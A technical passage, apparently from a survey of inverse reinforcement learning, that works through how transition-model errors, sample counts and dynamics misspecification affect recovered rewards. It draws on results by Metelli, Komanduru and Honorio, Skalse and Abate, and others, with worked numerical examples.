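**State-only rewards.** An agent starts in s0 and moves to s+ or s−, where it collects one more reward. Action a2 leads to each with probability 1/2. The expert takes a1, which leads to s+ with probability 1/2 + Δ/4, but the learner's model gives 1/2 − Δ/4. Each of the two entries is wrong by Δ/2, so the row error is Δ. If the reward depends only on the state, the true model requires s+ to be worth at least as much as s−, and the learner's model requires the opposite. The reward with 1 for s+ and −1 for s− is truly feasible. The closest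 reward that the learner accepts gives both states 0, at a distance of 1. (The main text of the paper prints the learner's inequality the wrong way round, but the proof derives it correctly.)

With Δ = 0.01, the two probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.4975, yet the feasible sets are as far apart as possible. If the reward may depend on the action, the learner can keep 1 and −1 for the final states, add Δ/4 to the reward for a1 in s0, and subtract Δ/4 from the reward for a2. The distance is then at most 0.0025.

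**Time-homogeneous rewards** may depend on the action but must be the same at every step. The expert takes a2 in s0 at the first step, then a1 at the second step if it is still in s0. Action a1 keeps the agent in s0 with probability 1/2. Action a2 keeps it there with probability 1/2 + Δ/4 under the true dynamics and 1/2 − Δ/4 in the learner's model. Under either action, the agent otherwise moves to s1.

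At the last step there is no future to consider, so a1 must have at least as high a reward as a2 in s0. At the first step, a2 can then be optimal only if its effect on the next state makes up for any difference in reward. In truth a2 is more likely to keep the agent in s0, so s0 must be at least as good as s1. In the learner's model, s1 must instead be at least as good as s0. The proof uses rewards of 1 for a1 in s0, 1 − Δ/12 for a2 in s0 and 1/2 for s1. The closest reward compatible with the learner's model sets all three to 3/4, which is a distance of 1/4 from the true reward. Changing the reward for s1 from 1/2 to −1 raises the distance to 1. A reward that could vary over time would avoid the problem by making a2 slightly better at the first step only.

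**Rewards with a required margin.** The example in the paper's Appendix C has the same states as the first example, but the reward may depend on the action, and every action the expert doesn't take must be worse by at least a stated amount. At the first step, the reward is 1 for a1 and −1 for a2. The final states now give a reward at every remaining step, 1 in s+ and −1 in s−. Suppose a1 leads to s+ with probability 0.51. Each later step adds 0.02 to its advantage over a2, so with 101 steps the advantage is 2 + 100 × 0.02 = 4.

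Under a model that gives a probability of 0.5, both actions have the same future, so only the first reward can separate them, by at most 2. This is less than the required margin of 4, so the learner's feasible set is empty. The paper gives the estimated probability as 0.49, but its proof needs 0.5, because with 0.49 the learner could restore the margin by swapping the rewards of s+ and s−.

The long horizon makes the shortfall large, but it also makes HΔ about 2, so the Lipschitz theorem would give no guarantee here even without the required margin. A two-step version avoids this objection. With a required margin of 2.02, the true model just allows the margin, but the learner's model still doesn't. If the definition also allows exact ties, as the printed one does, the learner's set is no longer empty, but it contains only ties and is at a distance of 1 from the true set.

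Metelli and colleagues conclude that a learner can't efficiently recover these restricted sets by estimating the transition model. They add that this limitation comes from how the problem is posed and doesn't show that state-only rewards are unlearnable in general. But dropping the restriction to state-only rewards also allows the trivial reward for copying the demonstrator, which is useless for transfer.

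### Why the β/2 rule still holds

The counterexamples are consistent with the β/2 rule of Komanduru and Honorio, which is also about state-only rewards and strict margins. The rule gives the error tolerated by a fixed problem with margin β, while the counterexamples use a new problem for each size of error. In the state-only example, the constraint vector has entries Δ/4 for s+ and −Δ/4 for s−, so β is Δ/4. The learner's vector has the opposite signs, so each entry is wrong by Δ/2, which is twice the margin and four times what the rule allows, however small Δ is. The margin also shrinks with the error in the time-homogeneous example. In the example with a required margin, the true model can only just meet the requirement, which leaves no room for error.

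For a fixed problem with a positive margin, even the state-only feasible sets converge as the model improves. The following argument, which isn't in either paper, gives a rate. Let ε be the largest error in any entry of a constraint vector, and let R be a truly feasible state-only reward with values between −1 and 1. Its absolute values sum to at most n, so its products under the learner's model are at least −nε. The best-separated reward R* has products of at least β − ε under that model. Mix the two, with weight w on R* and 1 − w on R. The mixture's products are at least

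w(β − ε) − (1 − w)nε,

which is non-negative for w = nε/β if nε ≤ β. No entry of R differs from the same entry of R* by more than 2, so the mixture is at most 2nε/β from R. The same argument works in the other direction, so the Hausdorff distance between the sets is at most 2nε/β.

In the three-state example, where β = 0.3, the sets stay within 0.2 of each other when the constraint vectors have an error of 0.01. No single constant works for all problems, because β can be arbitrarily close to zero. But the argument holds whichever model is true, so a learner that knows ε can use the margin of its estimated problem instead of the unknown β. If that margin is large compared with nε, the learner can restrict itself to state-only rewards and still trust the set, but it has no such assurance if the margin is small.

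### Grading rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them

The jumps in the counterexamples come partly from treating feasibility as all or nothing. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, propose a graded alternative. They score a reward by how much the expert loses under it:

score(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r).

J*(r) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn from the start of the task, and J_E(r) is what the expert's policy earns. A score of zero means the expert's policy earns that maximum, though it may not be optimal in states it never reaches. A higher score means the reward is less compatible with the demonstrations.

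In the paper's example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. Two candidate rewards both give the cake 1 and the soup 0, but the first gives the muffin 0.99 and the second gives it 0. Neither is feasible, because both give the cake a higher value than the muffin, but the first has a score of 0.01 and the second has a score of 1.

The learner's task is then to classify proposed rewards, accepting each one whose score is at or below a threshold. A threshold of zero accepts exactly the feasible set, and a higher threshold accepts more rewards. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm explores the environment until it can plan well for any reward, then uses the data it collects to estimate J*(r). It estimates J_E(r) by averaging the reward over recorded expert trajectories. If every estimated score is accurate to within 0.05, the algorithm can misclassify only rewards whose true score is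 within 0.05 of the threshold. Lowering the threshold by 0.05 prevents false acceptances, and raising it by 0.05 prevents false rejections.

The main reason given for replacing the feasible set is that it can't be learned efficiently when there are many states. Suppose an expert starts in one of S equally likely states and chooses once between a1 and a2. The reward is θ for a1 in every state and 0 for a2. If the expert takes a1 everywhere, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it takes a2 in even one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. The learner therefore has to query the expert in every state, even though the reward has only one unknown number. The score is much less sensitive to a single state. With 1,000 states, one exception raises the score of θ = 1 from 0 to 0.001.

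The score also changes gradually with the transition model, under any restriction on the reward. In the state-only counterexample, the reward with 1 for s+ and −1 for s− has a score of 0 under the true model and Δ/2 under the learner's. For Δ = 0.01, any threshold of at least 0.005 accepts it. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, an error in the model changes the value of any fixed policy by at most ½H(H − 1)Δ, and J*(r) by no more than that, so no score changes by more than H(H − 1)Δ.

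Scores are comparable only between rewards of similar size. Multiplying the second muffin reward by 0.01 lowers its score from 1 to 0.01, the same as the first reward's, although the expert's choice is still no better than the soup. As with margins, the learner has to normalise rewards before comparing them, or small ones will pass a threshold more easily. Lazzati and colleagues limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which doesn't prevent a reward from being scaled down to lower its score.

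A low score also doesn't mean that the reward is safe to optimise. An agent that optimises the first muffin reward will choose the cake. If the expert's intended reward is 1 for the muffin and −1 for the cake, the agent loses 2, the largest loss possible in this task. This can happen because the score of 0.01 limits only the expert's loss under the candidate reward, not the agent's loss under the intended one.

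## How much data recovery takes

After N observations of an action in a state, the typical error in each estimated transition probability is of order 1/√N, so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times the data. With this rate and the tolerances derived above, we can estimate how many observations a given margin requires.

Theorems about how much data recovery takes may concern transition data, which show where actions lead, or expert data, which show what the demonstrator chooses. Bounds on transition data usually treat the expert's policy as known, while bounds on expert data usually treat the dynamics as known. A theorem that requires little data of one kind can therefore depend on having unlimited data of the other.

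### A sufficient number of transitions

Komanduru and Honorio prove that, for a β-strictly separable problem, their linear program returns a feasible reward with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples m is at least

64/(αβ²) · (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ).

The derivation of the formula starts from the β/2 rule, which allows an error of β/2 in the constraint vectors. Dividing β/2 by the conversion factor 2((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)² gives η, the error the learner can allow in a single transition probability. A concentration inequality, which limits how far sample frequencies stray from true probabilities, then shows that 4/(αη²) · log(4nk/δ) samples keep every estimated transition probability within η of its true value. Substituting for η gives the formula.

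The squared factor in the middle reflects how errors compound over future steps. In the two-state example, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies this factor by about a thousand, although the margin stays the same. The logarithm accounts for the nk transition rows, which must all be accurate at once. It also makes the sample count grow slowly as the required confidence rises. In the same example, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 less than doubles the count.

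The remaining factor, 1/α, accounts for the episodes needed to reach each state. In the proof, every episode starts in the same state, and the learner takes a1 once and then tests an action wherever it lands. It lands in each state with probability at least α. Since these probabilities sum to 1 over the n states, α can't exceed 1/n. Komanduru and Honorio summarize the growth as n² log(nk)/β², but 1/α contributes at least another factor of n. The proof also uses m episodes for each action separately, so a learner that can test only one action per episode needs km in total.

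The published version also gives a lower rate for sparse transitions, because its squared factor grows with d² instead of n², where d is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row. For the grid of 100 cells with five successors each and γ = 0.9, this cuts the count by a factor of about 380. But no cell in such a grid leads to all 100 cells in one step, so α as defined above would be zero. The learner benefits only if it can start episodes in random cells. α is then the probability of starting in the least likely cell, which is at most 0.01.

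### Counting samples in the two-state example

In the two-state example, a1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.1, so α = 0.1. With β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 64 × 36 × 5.77/0.001, or about 13.3 million samples.

A direct calculation shows that far fewer observations are enough. The program returns a correctly ranked reward if every estimated probability is within 0.05 of the truth. By Hoeffding's inequality, the frequency from N observations differs from the true probability by 0.05 or more with probability at most 2 exp(−0.005N). With four state-action pairs, keeping the total failure probability to at most 5% requires 8 exp(−0.005N) ≤ 0.05. This gives 1,016 observations per pair, or 4,064 in all.

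The formula therefore gives a sample count about 3,300 times as large. A factor of 144 comes from the tolerance, which is twelve times stricter than this problem requires. Most of the rest comes from waiting for visits to state 2, which only one episode in ten reaches, and from a looser concentration inequality. Komanduru and Honorio bound the error in cumulative probabilities and obtain each single probability as the difference between two of them, which doubles the error and so quadruples the number of samples.

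Even 1,016 is a conservative figure. In practice, the estimates only need to show that a1 is more likely than a2 to lead from state 2 to state 1, and a normal approximation suggests that about 80 observations per pair are enough for 95 per cent confidence. All these counts are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a learner with fewer samples than a theorem specifies may still have enough.

A learner can't compute m in advance without knowing β. It can instead collect data until its solution passes the earlier check, Σ |R̂(s)| ≤ 1/ε, with ε computed from the number of samples so far. In the two-state example the sum is about 10, so the check passes once ε falls to 0.1. By the published formulas, this takes about 3.3 million samples, a quarter of the number needed to guarantee success in advance. If the learner repeats the check as data arrive, it should divide δ among the checks, because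 each check adds a chance of error.

### Removing the factor of n²

The n² in the formula comes from the method of proof. The following calculation, which isn't in either of Komanduru and Honorio's papers, avoids it by applying the concentration inequality to predicted values instead of individual probabilities.

Let V_j be the true value function of a reward of 1 in state j and 0 elsewhere when the agent always takes a1. As before, its span is at most 1/(1 − γ). Let ζ be the largest error in the predicted next value, Σ (P̂_a(i,s) − P_a(i,s)) V_j(s), over all states i, actions a and rewards j. In the earlier span derivation, the two transition rows now contribute at most 2ζ to the error in a constraint vector, and the error in the value function contributes at most 2γζ/(1 − γ). Together,

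ε ≤ 2ζ/(1 − γ).

Each predicted value is an average of N observations from a range of width 1/(1 − γ), so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. There are n²k such averages. Setting ε = β/2 gives

N = 8 log(2n²k/δ)/(β²(1 − γ)⁴)

observations per state-action pair. The number of states now appears only inside the logarithm, although the total still grows with the nk pairs.

For the two-state example, this gives about 295,000 observations in total. The gain is much larger in big problems. In the 100-cell grid with five actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, each pair needs about 22,000 times fewer observations than the conversion factor with n implies, and nearly 60 times fewer than the version with d implies.

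### Why the count grows as 1/β²

No better proof or algorithm can remove the factor 1/β². Suppose there are two states, and the learner knows that action a2 leads to each with probability 1/2. Action a1 leads to state 1 with the same probability from both states, either 1/2 + β or 1/2 − β. The constraint vector is (β, −β) in the first case and (−β, β) in the second, so the margin is β either way. The demonstrator always takes a1 in both cases.

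A non-constant reward must rank state 1 higher to fit the first case and state 2 higher to fit the second. To return a non-constant feasible reward, the learner must therefore identify the case using only observations of where a1 leads, which is like working out which way a coin is biased from its flips. After m flips, the expected numbers of heads under the two biases differ by 2βm, while the standard deviation is about √m/2, so the learner can reliably tell the biases apart only once m is of order 1/β².

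The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality quantifies this by bounding the errors of any test from below in terms of the information in each flip, which here is 2β log((1 + 2β)/(1 − 2β)), or about 8β². For an error probability of at most 5 per cent under either bias, the learner needs at least 20 flips when β = 0.1 and about 2,000 when β = 0.01. Choosing the majority outcome achieves this with 150 and 15,000 flips respectively. Both the lower bound and the number sufficient for majority choice grow as 1/β², so the number of flips required does too.

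### The 2019 experiments

Komanduru and Honorio tested their program on 60 random problems with γ = 0.1 and β of about 0.0032. Half had five states and five actions, and half had seven of each. In most of the problems, an action led to a few states with high probability and to the rest with low probability. The learner estimated the dynamics from trajectories with random starting states and uniformly random actions. A trial succeeded if the demonstrated policy was optimal for the recovered reward under the true dynamics.

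The success rate rose with the number of samples and reached almost 100 per cent. Ng and Russell's program, given the same estimates, succeeded far less often, probably because it accepts ties. Two further runs made the same comparison, one with uniformly drawn transition rows and one with ten states and ten actions. Thirty successes out of thirty are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

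The captions describe a vertical line in each plot as the theorem's sample complexity, but the experimental description omits the α and δ needed to compute it. With five states and δ = 0.05, the full formula gives at least 710 million samples, because α can't exceed 1/5. The text describes the sufficient number only as being of order n² log(nk)/β², which comes to 7.9 million without any constants.

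It is therefore unclear which quantity the line marks. According to the text, the program reached 100 per cent success shortly after the line. A sufficient number would already guarantee a success rate of 1 − δ at the line, so the line may leave out the constants, but a few failures in 30 trials would fit either reading. If the line is far below 142 million, it can't represent the full formula at δ = 0.05. The experiments support the ranking of the two programs better than they support the theorem's constant.

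### Lower bounds for finding one reward

In their 2021 paper, Komanduru and Honorio look for a number of samples below which every method must fail. They use the two-action problems mentioned earlier, built from evenly spread points on a sphere (a spherical code), with one problem for each group of neighbouring points. The problems differ only in a2. No reward strictly fits more than one problem, so finding a strictly fitting reward also identifies the problem.

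Fano's inequality then limits how well anyone can guess. With M equally likely problems and an amount I of information about which is the true one, measured in natural logarithms, the error probability is at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log M. The simplest version of the construction has n problems, and each transition carries about 2n(n − 2)β² of information when β is small. Any method therefore fails at least half the time if it sees a single trajectory with fewer than about

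(½ log n − log 2)/(2n(n − 2)β²)

states, which is of order log n/(n²β²). If β is close to the largest value the construction allows, about 1/√(2n³), the bound becomes order n log n.

The constants in the lower bound are small. The bound is trivial for four or fewer states, and for 100 states the n log n version requires a trajectory of only 47 states, which is too short to visit every state once. With seven states and β = 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples, while the sufficient number at δ = 0.05 is at least 1.4 billion.

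Komanduru and Honorio also repeated their seven-state experiment with three more methods, one of them Bayesian. All five methods succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound. This barely tests the bound, because 370 samples give fewer than eight observations for each of the 49 state-action pairs, and the margin is only 0.0032.

### The price of the whole feasible set

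Estimating every compatible reward takes more data than estimating one. Metelli and colleagues study this for tasks of H steps, with a simulator that the learner can query for any state, action and step. Let ε now be the allowed Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true feasible sets. If the dynamics can change from step to step, any learner that achieves this with probability 1 − δ needs, in the worst problem, an expected number of queries of at least

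(H³nk/(1024ε²)) · (½ log(1/δ) + n/5).

If the dynamics stay the same, H² replaces H³ and the constant is 1/512. The theorem requires at least nine states, two actions and twelve steps, and δ ≤ 1/32. It assumes the expert's policy is known, so it covers only transition data.

The two terms in the second bracket come from different hard problems. In the problem that gives the log(1/δ) term, one of the alternative actions is slightly more likely than the others to reach a good state, and the learner has to find out which, as in the coin problem but with k coins.

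For the term n/5, each alternative action shifts the probabilities of about n next states slightly up or down. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with n, and telling them apart takes data in proportion to n. Whichever pattern the learner gets wrong, the feasible set contains a reward whose value function lines up with it. Accurate predictions for n fixed value functions are enough to recover one reward from the linear program, as in the calculation above, but recovering the whole set requires accurate predictions for all value functions at once. The 2021 predecessor of this work used a less demanding criterion, so it needed order γ²nk/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) queries, without the extra factor of n.

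Metelli and colleagues also show that the number of queries needed when sampling every state, action and step equally often grows at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. But the bounds can be far apart in value. For 10 states, 5 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the lower bound is about 32,000 queries and the upper bound for this method is about 9 billion.

### Recorded episodes and active exploration

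When the expert's policy isn't known, it may be the part that takes the least data to learn. In the two-state example, one observation of a deterministic expert in each state reveals the whole policy, compared with the 4,064 transitions from the direct calculation. Half of those transitions are observations of a2, which this expert never takes. If an expert randomises, the learner also has to see the expert's rare optimal actions. An action that the expert takes 5 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of appearing within 59 visits.

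*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) counts both kinds of data together, in episodes of H steps. In the offline setting, the learner receives episodes recorded under a fixed behaviour policy. For each visited state, it also sees either an action the expert would take or whether the recorded action is one the expert would take. In the online setting, the learner chooses the actions itself and gets the same feedback.

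They measure error in terms of a policy's value. Every feasible reward comes from a value function v and a set of shortfalls h, so they compare the true and estimated rewards built from the same v and h. The two rewards must give a chosen evaluation policy values within ε of each other, on average over the states it visits. Their results for the full range of v and h, omitting logarithmic factors and terms of order 1/ε, are as follows.

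| Data | Sufficient episodes | Necessary episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | H⁴n²C*/ε² | H²nC* min(n,k)/ε² |
| Online, for all evaluation policies | H⁴n²k/ε² | H³nk min(n,k)/ε² |

C* measures how well the recorded behaviour covers the evaluation policy. Each combination of step, state and action has a ratio, which is how often the evaluation policy reaches it divided by how often the recorded behaviour does. C* is the sum of these ratios divided by Hn. In the three-state example, if the recordings come from the soft-optimal expert that takes a2 about 6 per cent of the time, then over a long task C* is about 2 for judging the expert's own policy and about 24 for a policy that always takes a2.

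If the recordings are the expert's trajectories and the expert's policy is also the evaluation policy, H³n²/ε² episodes are enough for rewards between −1 and 1. Zhao and colleagues set C* = 1 for this case, which fits a deterministic expert. An expert that randomises among all k actions can have a C* as high as k.

An exactly optimal expert may never show where a2 leads. To handle this, the method subtracts a penalty from each action's reward. The penalty is larger when there are fewer observations, so that with high probability the estimate r̂ never exceeds the true reward r built from the same v and h.

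Suppose the expert earns at most ε less under r̂ than under r. An agent that optimises r̂ earns at least as much as the expert under r̂, and it earns at least as much under r as under r̂ because r is never lower than r̂. Under r, it therefore earns at most ε less than the expert. The guarantee covers performance in the same environment and doesn't mean that the learner has learned what a2 does. It also compares rewards with the same v and h, and the learner still doesn't know which v and h describe the demonstrator.

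Rare expert actions affect only the smaller terms. If the expert takes each of its actions with probability at least p, and the learner sees sampled expert actions, the extra data needed offline is of order H²nC*/(pε). The online theorem is more restrictive because it requires ε to be at most 1/(H⁹(nk)⁶). For ten steps, ten states and five actions, that is about 6 × 10⁻²⁰, so the theorem describes a limiting growth rate and gives no usable estimate of the data needed for ordinary accuracies.

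### Soft-optimal experts

With a soft-optimal expert, the learner estimates how strongly the expert prefers one action to another instead of testing which one it prefers. In the three-state example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the expert with reward (1, 0, 0) prefers a1 to a2 by 0.27 in soft Q-value. A learner can estimate this gap by observing N decisions and inverting the exponential rule. The standard error is about λ/√(Nπ(a1)π(a2)), or 0.013 after a thousand decisions, and the squared error falls as 1/N.

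A more decisive expert is harder to measure. If the reward is (3, 0, 0), the gap is 0.81 and the expert takes a2 about three times in 10,000 decisions. A thousand decisions will probably contain no a2, in which case the learner can conclude only that the expert strongly prefers a1.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the 1/N rate to sequential tasks, where N is the number of independent expert trajectories and the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In a deterministic environment where the expert's reward has this form, the squared error in the weights is of order λd/N, and a lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. This error measure gives little weight to directions where changing the reward barely affects behaviour, so the ordinary error in those directions can be much larger.

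The theorem requires exact dynamics because it assumes that the learner can compute the soft-optimal policy for any candidate reward in the true environment. It also assumes that every change in the weights changes behaviour, and that N exceeds a threshold that grows as λ shrinks. If no weighted sum of the features explains the expert's behaviour, the estimate converges to the best-fitting weights instead. In random environments the rate is still 1/N, but the constant can be larger because random transitions add noise to the features the expert collects. Fitting the expert's action probabilities by maximum likelihood might avoid this noise, but the optimisation problem is no longer convex in general.

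Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use one long recording of N state-action pairs. They first estimate the expert's policy, then choose, among the rewards compatible with it, the one with the smallest mean square over the situations the expert encounters. If the true policy belongs to a class with D parameters, the squared error is of order λ²Dτ/N, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the smallest action probability. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps until the current state barely depends on the starting state.

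If the learner knows only that the soft Q-function is smooth, the error falls more slowly. With q state variables and b degrees of smoothness, the squared error falls as N^(−2b/(2b+q)), again up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that this exponent can't be improved. For b = 2, a tenfold reduction in squared error takes about 32 times as much data with two state variables and about 316 times as much with six.

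These rates apply to recovering the reward with the smallest mean square, which can be far from the intended one. For the expert with reward (1, 0, 0) in the three-state example, the recovered reward approaches about 0.02 for a1 and −0.25 for a2, and these values vary by only about 0.03 between states. More data bring the learner closer to this reward, under which the expert mainly dislikes a2 and hardly cares about state 1.

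The rates also assume exact dynamics in the second step. When the dynamics are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the transition model with p basis functions of the state. For transition densities with b degrees of smoothness, this adds an error of order p^(−b/q)/(1 − γ). Increasing p reduces this error, but adding demonstrations at the same p doesn't.

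## When the assumed dynamics are wrong and more data does not help

More data doesn't correct a biased simulator, a model that merges different states, or a demonstrator's false beliefs, so the error in the recovered reward stops shrinking before it reaches zero.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a bound in which this floor is a separate term. In their setting, people compare pairs of trajectories instead of giving demonstrations, and the learner uses a learned model to infer the hidden state from noisy observations. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Another comes from the inaccuracy of the learned model, and more comparisons don't remove it. The model introduces error at every step, but if the influence of the environment's past fades quickly enough, each step passes on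 at most a fraction q of the expected error so far and adds at most c, so the total stays below c/(1 − q).

Under those conditions, a slightly wrong model does limited damage. When a learner infers rewards from demonstrations, there is no such guarantee in general.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

To tell whether a small model error causes a small reward error, we need a measure of reward error. Comparing rewards entry by entry is misleading. The rewards (1, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 0) look far apart but have the same optimal policies. Entry by entry, (0.01, 0, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0) look close, even though one is the negative of the other. Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison), whose standard version has three steps.

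1. Remove the parts of the reward that can't affect how it ranks policies in the given environment. These are potential shaping and any change to next-state rewards that leaves each action's expected reward the same. Of all rewards that differ only in these ways, keep the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide the result by its Euclidean length, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two standardised rewards.

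The distance ranges from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the standardised rewards are exact opposites. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards.

The STARC distance between two rewards also limits regret. Suppose an agent switches to a policy whose return under the second reward is at least as high as the old policy's. The loss under the first reward, as a fraction of the range of returns possible under that reward, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such switch, this loss is also at least another constant times the distance. Skalse and Abate prove that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

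In the three-state example, γ = 0.9. From every state, action a1 leads to the three states with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a2 with probabilities (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Step 1 can also use a fixed policy's value function, in which case it replaces each reward with the action's advantage over that policy. If the policy is "always a1", the reward (1, 0, 0) becomes 0 for a1 and −0.27 for a2 in every state, and (1, 2, 0) becomes 0 and −0.09. These results are identical after rescaling, so the distance between the two rewards is 0. The reward (0, 0, 1) becomes 0 and +0.18, so its distance from each of the other two is 1.

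### Why an arbitrarily small error is enough

Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator with reward (1, 0, 0) acts in this environment, but the learner assumes that a2 has transition probabilities (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The learner sees unlimited demonstrations and considers rewards that may depend on the next state. One candidate is (1, 0, 0). Another adds −2 to this reward whenever a2 leads to state 2 and adds 5 whenever a2 leads to state 3.

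Under the learner's model, the expected added reward is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 = 0, so it does not change the predicted behaviour and no demonstration can provide evidence against it. Under the true dynamics, it is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.3 × 5 = 0.7. This exceeds a1's previous advantage of 0.27, so a2 is better in every state under the candidate reward. The candidate's STARC distance from the intended reward is 1, the maximum.

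The same construction works for any error in the transition model. If the learner's row of transition probabilities differs from the true row, some reward term that depends on the next state has an expected value of zero under the learner's row but not under the true one. Adding a large positive multiple of this term to a reward gives one candidate, and adding a large negative multiple gives another. Both fit the demonstrations equally well under the learner's model. In the true environment, the added terms dominate the rest of the reward as the multiples grow, and the distance between the candidates approaches 1, the distance between exact opposites. In the limit, the intended reward is therefore at least 0.5 from one of them.

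Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed transition function differs from the demonstrator's in even one state, it is impossible to guarantee that the recovered reward lies within ε of the intended one for any ε below 0.5. This holds whether one measures the distance in the demonstrator's environment, the learner's or a third. The theorem covers optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, and any other whose behaviour depends on next-state rewards only through their expected values.

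They prove the same for a wrong discount factor, provided actions affect what happens next. Reward shaping that cancels out under the learner's γ leaves a small incentive under the demonstrator's γ, and the learner can scale up the shaping until this incentive dominates.

Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. With λ = 0.1, a soft-optimal demonstrator takes a1 about 50.7 per cent of the time under the reward (0.01, 0, 0) and 49.3 per cent under (−0.01, 0, 0), although the two rewards are at distance 1. The problem here arises only because the rewards are close to zero, so requiring a minimum reward size would exclude this counterexample. A wrong λ is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

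### Why the tolerance results still hold

The smaller the model error, the more the rewards must differ between next states to change an action's expected reward by the same amount. If the rewards for one action differ by at most B between next states, a row error of Δ can change that action's expected reward by at most ½ΔB. In the example, B is 7 and Δ is 0.2, which gives exactly 0.7. To overturn the gap of 0.27, the rewards must differ by more than 2.7 when the two wrong entries are each off by 0.1, and by more than 270 when they are each off by 0.001, which the theorem allows because it puts no limit on B.

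The span bound derived earlier contains such a limit, because the error it allows is proportional to the span of the value function. The β/2 rule of Komanduru and Honorio covers only state-based rewards, which excludes the payments, and it assumes a fixed margin. It guarantees a feasible reward but not one close to the intended reward.

Metelli and colleagues' Lipschitz theorem also guarantees only that at least one of the learner's candidates is close to the intended reward, whereas Skalse and Abate require every candidate to be close. In the example, the intended reward (1, 0, 0) always remains in the candidate set, but the learner cannot use the demonstrations to tell it apart from the candidate that favours a2.

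### A practical warning or a worst case

Skalse and Abate present the theorem as a reason to use IRL cautiously when the goal is to learn what people want. They point out that every intended reward, not just a strange one, has a distant candidate, so assumptions about the demonstrator's reward alone don't help. A rule for choosing among the candidates doesn't help on its own either, because if two rewards at distance 1 produce the same behaviour, any rule that returns one reward for that behaviour must be off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

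Using both assumptions together is more promising. When the model error is small, the distant candidates in the example have very large reward terms that depend on the next state. A learner that prefers modest rewards will go badly wrong only if the demonstrator's own reward contains such terms. Skalse and Abate consider restricting the true and learned rewards to the same class, and expect their results to be largely unaffected. But their theorem on how robustness carries over from a restricted class to all rewards does not apply when the learner's model is already too ambiguous over all rewards. A wrong transition function makes the model too ambiguous in this way, so the theorem doesn't rule out robustness within the class.

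A calculation suggests that restricting rewards to depend only on the state can make a difference. In the modified three-state example, a2 has probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) from state 2, and exact dynamics identify the reward (1, 0, 0) up to a constant. Suppose the learner assumes (0.31, 0.4, 0.29) for a2 in states 1 and 3 instead of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Solving the same equations then gives about (1.026, −0.026, 0) plus a constant. Reducing the error in the probabilities from 0.01 to 0.001 also reduces the error in the reward by a factor of about ten. The reward error would be larger relative to the probability error if the two actions had more similar effects, but a small error in the probabilities still wouldn't make the reward jump.

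Experiments give this reading some support. Skalse and Abate cite Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce these errors. However, those experiments varied the model of the person, not necessarily the transition model.

The theorem is therefore a serious concern when fitting a flexible, unbounded reward that depends on the next state. For a bounded or state-only reward, it is closer to a worst case, and the damage depends on the margin and on how well the actions separate the states.

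### Learning from an expert in a different environment

The transition model can be accurate for the learner but not for the expert. For example, an autonomous car may learn from demonstrations recorded on a car with different brakes. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines how much this mismatch reduces performance.

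Their learner knows its own environment and how often the expert visits each state, weighted by the discount factor. It looks for the most random policy that reproduces these visit frequencies in its own environment, and the reward comes out as a by-product. They consider only state-based rewards, since an action that is good with one set of brakes may be bad with another. They then compare two learners. One sees an expert that is optimal in the learner's environment, and the other sees an expert that is optimal in a different one. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, the difference between the learners' returns is at most

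γΔR_max/(1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the largest row error between the two environments.

The bound has a short derivation. Each learner reproduces its expert's visits exactly, so it earns what the expert earned in the expert's own environment. The gap is therefore the difference between the highest returns available in the two environments. The highest return can't change by more than the return of some fixed policy does, so bounding the change for any fixed policy is enough. For a fixed policy, the mismatch changes the predicted next value by at most ½Δ span(V), and discounting over all steps multiplies this by γ/(1 − γ). Substituting span(V) ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ) gives the bound.

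Subtracting 0.5 from rewards between 0 and 1 gives an R_max of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the loss is then at most 45Δ, out of a maximum return of 10 under the original rewards. The bound guarantees a loss of no more than 0.5 only if Δ is at most about 0.011. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so no smaller one holds for all problems.

This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Skalse and Abate, because the bound limits a policy's loss without establishing that the reward is right. Viano and colleagues also prove that a fixed reward produces similar soft-optimal policies in similar environments. Inferring rewards from behaviour isn't stable in this way, because quite different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

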